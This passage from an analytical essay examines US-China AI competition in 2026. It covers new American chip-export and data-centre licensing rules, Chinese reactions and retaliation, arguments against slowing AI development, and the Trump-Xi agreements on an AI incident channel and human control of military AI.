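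Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company.

In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) called the United States "the global leader" and said the aim was to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from getting around existing controls. It did not claim that China was about to catch up. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. That week, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, but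 also that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since a country can have good models and poor chips, but they support different arguments.

Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt. Moonshot prefers to rent computing power overseas, and Chinese capacity could not make up the shortfall, according to a person Reuters interviewed for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times). If the company loses all its overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. Moonshot is now looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers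 whether it can train on their processors. These accounts are anonymous, and companies that want the rule softened have reason to stress the damage. If they are accurate, Washington is changing the trend that its analysts are trying to forecast.

### The argument against slowing down

In the autumn of 2026, fear of losing to China also entered the debate over the pace of American AI. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Many opponents of a slowdown say it would hand China the lead. A Bloomberg columnist pointed out after K3 that China's progress could even be a "gift" to American AI companies, because it strengthens their case against regulation. The US Air Force similarly stood to gain from its high estimates of Soviet missiles.

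Whether a slowdown would give China the lead depends on how long it lasts and what Chinese companies do in the meantime. Epoch AI found that China trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. If that gap still held and every American company stopped for three months while Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the lead would shrink to four months. China would catch up only if the halt lasted seven. Even this probably overstates the danger, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would slow down if they had less to copy. They also have much less computing power, and ChinaTalk argues that American companies could therefore slow down modestly without losing the lead.

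The argument is stronger for particular skills. In cyber tasks the lag is four to seven months by the British figures, so a three-month halt might leave the United States only one month ahead. A halt might also be hard to end on time, and officials can't be sure that China isn't keeping better models private. These are reasons to keep a slowdown short or to exempt defensive work, but they do not show that any slowdown would lose the race.

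In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that overrates the follower gives up safety and gains nothing, since it would have won anyway. The argument against slowing down could lead a government to do the same, even without a surprise, because people can repeat it as long as they think the rival is close. But it is hard to show that the argument has changed a decision, because an administration that dislikes regulation for economic reasons would probably oppose a slowdown even if China were three years behind.

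### How Beijing reads the measures

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold China back. On 17 November a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the new rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said Washington had overstretched the idea of national security and was suppressing China's high-tech industries without justification. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China does not appear to have taken any by the end of the month.

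Chinese commentators gave a less alarming explanation. Chen Hong, an academic in Shanghai, told the Global Times that domestic political pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving the policy (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). American lawyers and journalists described the rule similarly. A government that blames American infighting has less reason to fear that the controls are the first step towards an attack. But the Communist Party controls the Global Times, and Chen's comments may not reflect what Chinese leaders say in private. Experts in the same article said that the rule would not stop China's steady development in AI, which Beijing would also want its public to believe.

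China has retaliated mostly through trade restrictions. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS released that month's chip rules, Beijing banned the export of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons, to the United States. In October 2025, after Washington extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, and within weeks the two presidents agreed to suspend the new measures for a year. This was probably the sharpest escalation over technology in the period, and it did not follow a discovery by either government about the other's AI.

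China is also trying to depend less on the United States. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were placing few orders for the H200, even though Washington would license it, as they tried to build their own chips. The controls give China a reason to do this. Every chip it makes at home leaves Washington with less influence, and also with less information, since American officials can count H200 licences more easily than chips from a Chinese factory.

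### The talks

The two governments kept talking throughout these disputes. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. Bessent had warned in July that Chinese companies could face sanctions, but just before the September summit he met Chinese officials and worked on setting up a crisis channel.

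At that summit the governments agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents and on what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, a series of meetings on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next due by November. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Some compared the channel to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

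The November rule came out three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen and could have spoiled the meeting, but Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This is wider than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The evidence for the new agreement so far is Bessent's description in a television interview, and he mentioned no way of checking compliance.

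The agreement on the channel came ten weeks after K3, which may have made the subject more urgent without putting it on the agenda. A government has more reason to negotiate with a rival it rates highly, and Berkowitz writes that the pact acknowledges China as a serious competitor. In Bas and Coe's work on nuclear programmes, deals also become more likely when the other side thinks success is near. But the leaders had already met in May, and Ng lists better communication about AI among the results of the earlier summits.

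These agreements do little to correct a mistaken estimate. Beijing could use a channel to explain that a new data centre serves online shoppers, but a government hiding a breakthrough would say the same. Fearon uses similar reasoning to explain why rivals do not simply tell each other how strong they are. A channel is more useful after an accident. If a Chinese AI system broke into an American hospital's computers by mistake, Beijing could say so quickly, and Washington might believe an admission more readily than a denial.

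### How far up the ladder

Neither error has taken the two countries past the second rung of the ladder, at least in public.

| Situation | Racing | Export controls | Sabotage or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States discovers that it underestimated China (R1, K3) | Calls to compete harder | Threats of sanctions; some support for the H20 and remote-access rules | None on record |
| The United States fears a strong or fast-rising China without a surprise | Arguments against slowing down | Chip controls since 2022 | None on record |
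| China fears that the United States will hold it back | Investment in its own chips | Limits on minerals and rare earths | None on record |

The last column is uncertain because a successful act of sabotage might look like an ordinary fault in a data centre. Each government also accuses the other of hacking, and American officials allege that Chinese companies have stolen models and smuggled chips. These allegations are not examples of the third rung, because theft is meant to help the thief catch up, while sabotage is meant to stop the rival.

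Two quiet surprises are weak evidence of how often a surprise would lead to something worse, such as sabotage. If one surprise in ten led to sabotage, there would still be an 81 per cent chance of seeing none in two cases. Even if half did, the chance would be 25 per cent.

Politics also favoured restraint. K3 came out between two summits, when Trump wanted to protect a trade truce. The same wish had kept DeepSeek off the Entity List. R1 appeared before the truce, and the toughest chip measure of the following months came during the tariff war of April 2025. The state of US-China relations may therefore have shaped the response at least as much as the size of the surprise. A president already in a crisis over Taiwan might have reacted very differently to K3.

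Both surprises were also fairly mild. The United States still had the better models afterwards, and because the Chinese companies published their weights, outsiders could soon test what they had underestimated. In this respect the surprises were closer to the yearly satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites than to Sputnik, and much less frightening than a spy's report of a secret system that nobody can examine. Beijing has not yet discovered, on the same public scale, that it had badly underestimated American AI. If the November rule delays Chinese models as much as Moonshot fears, Chinese leaders will face a different situation in 2027, a lag that grows because Washington chose to lengthen it.
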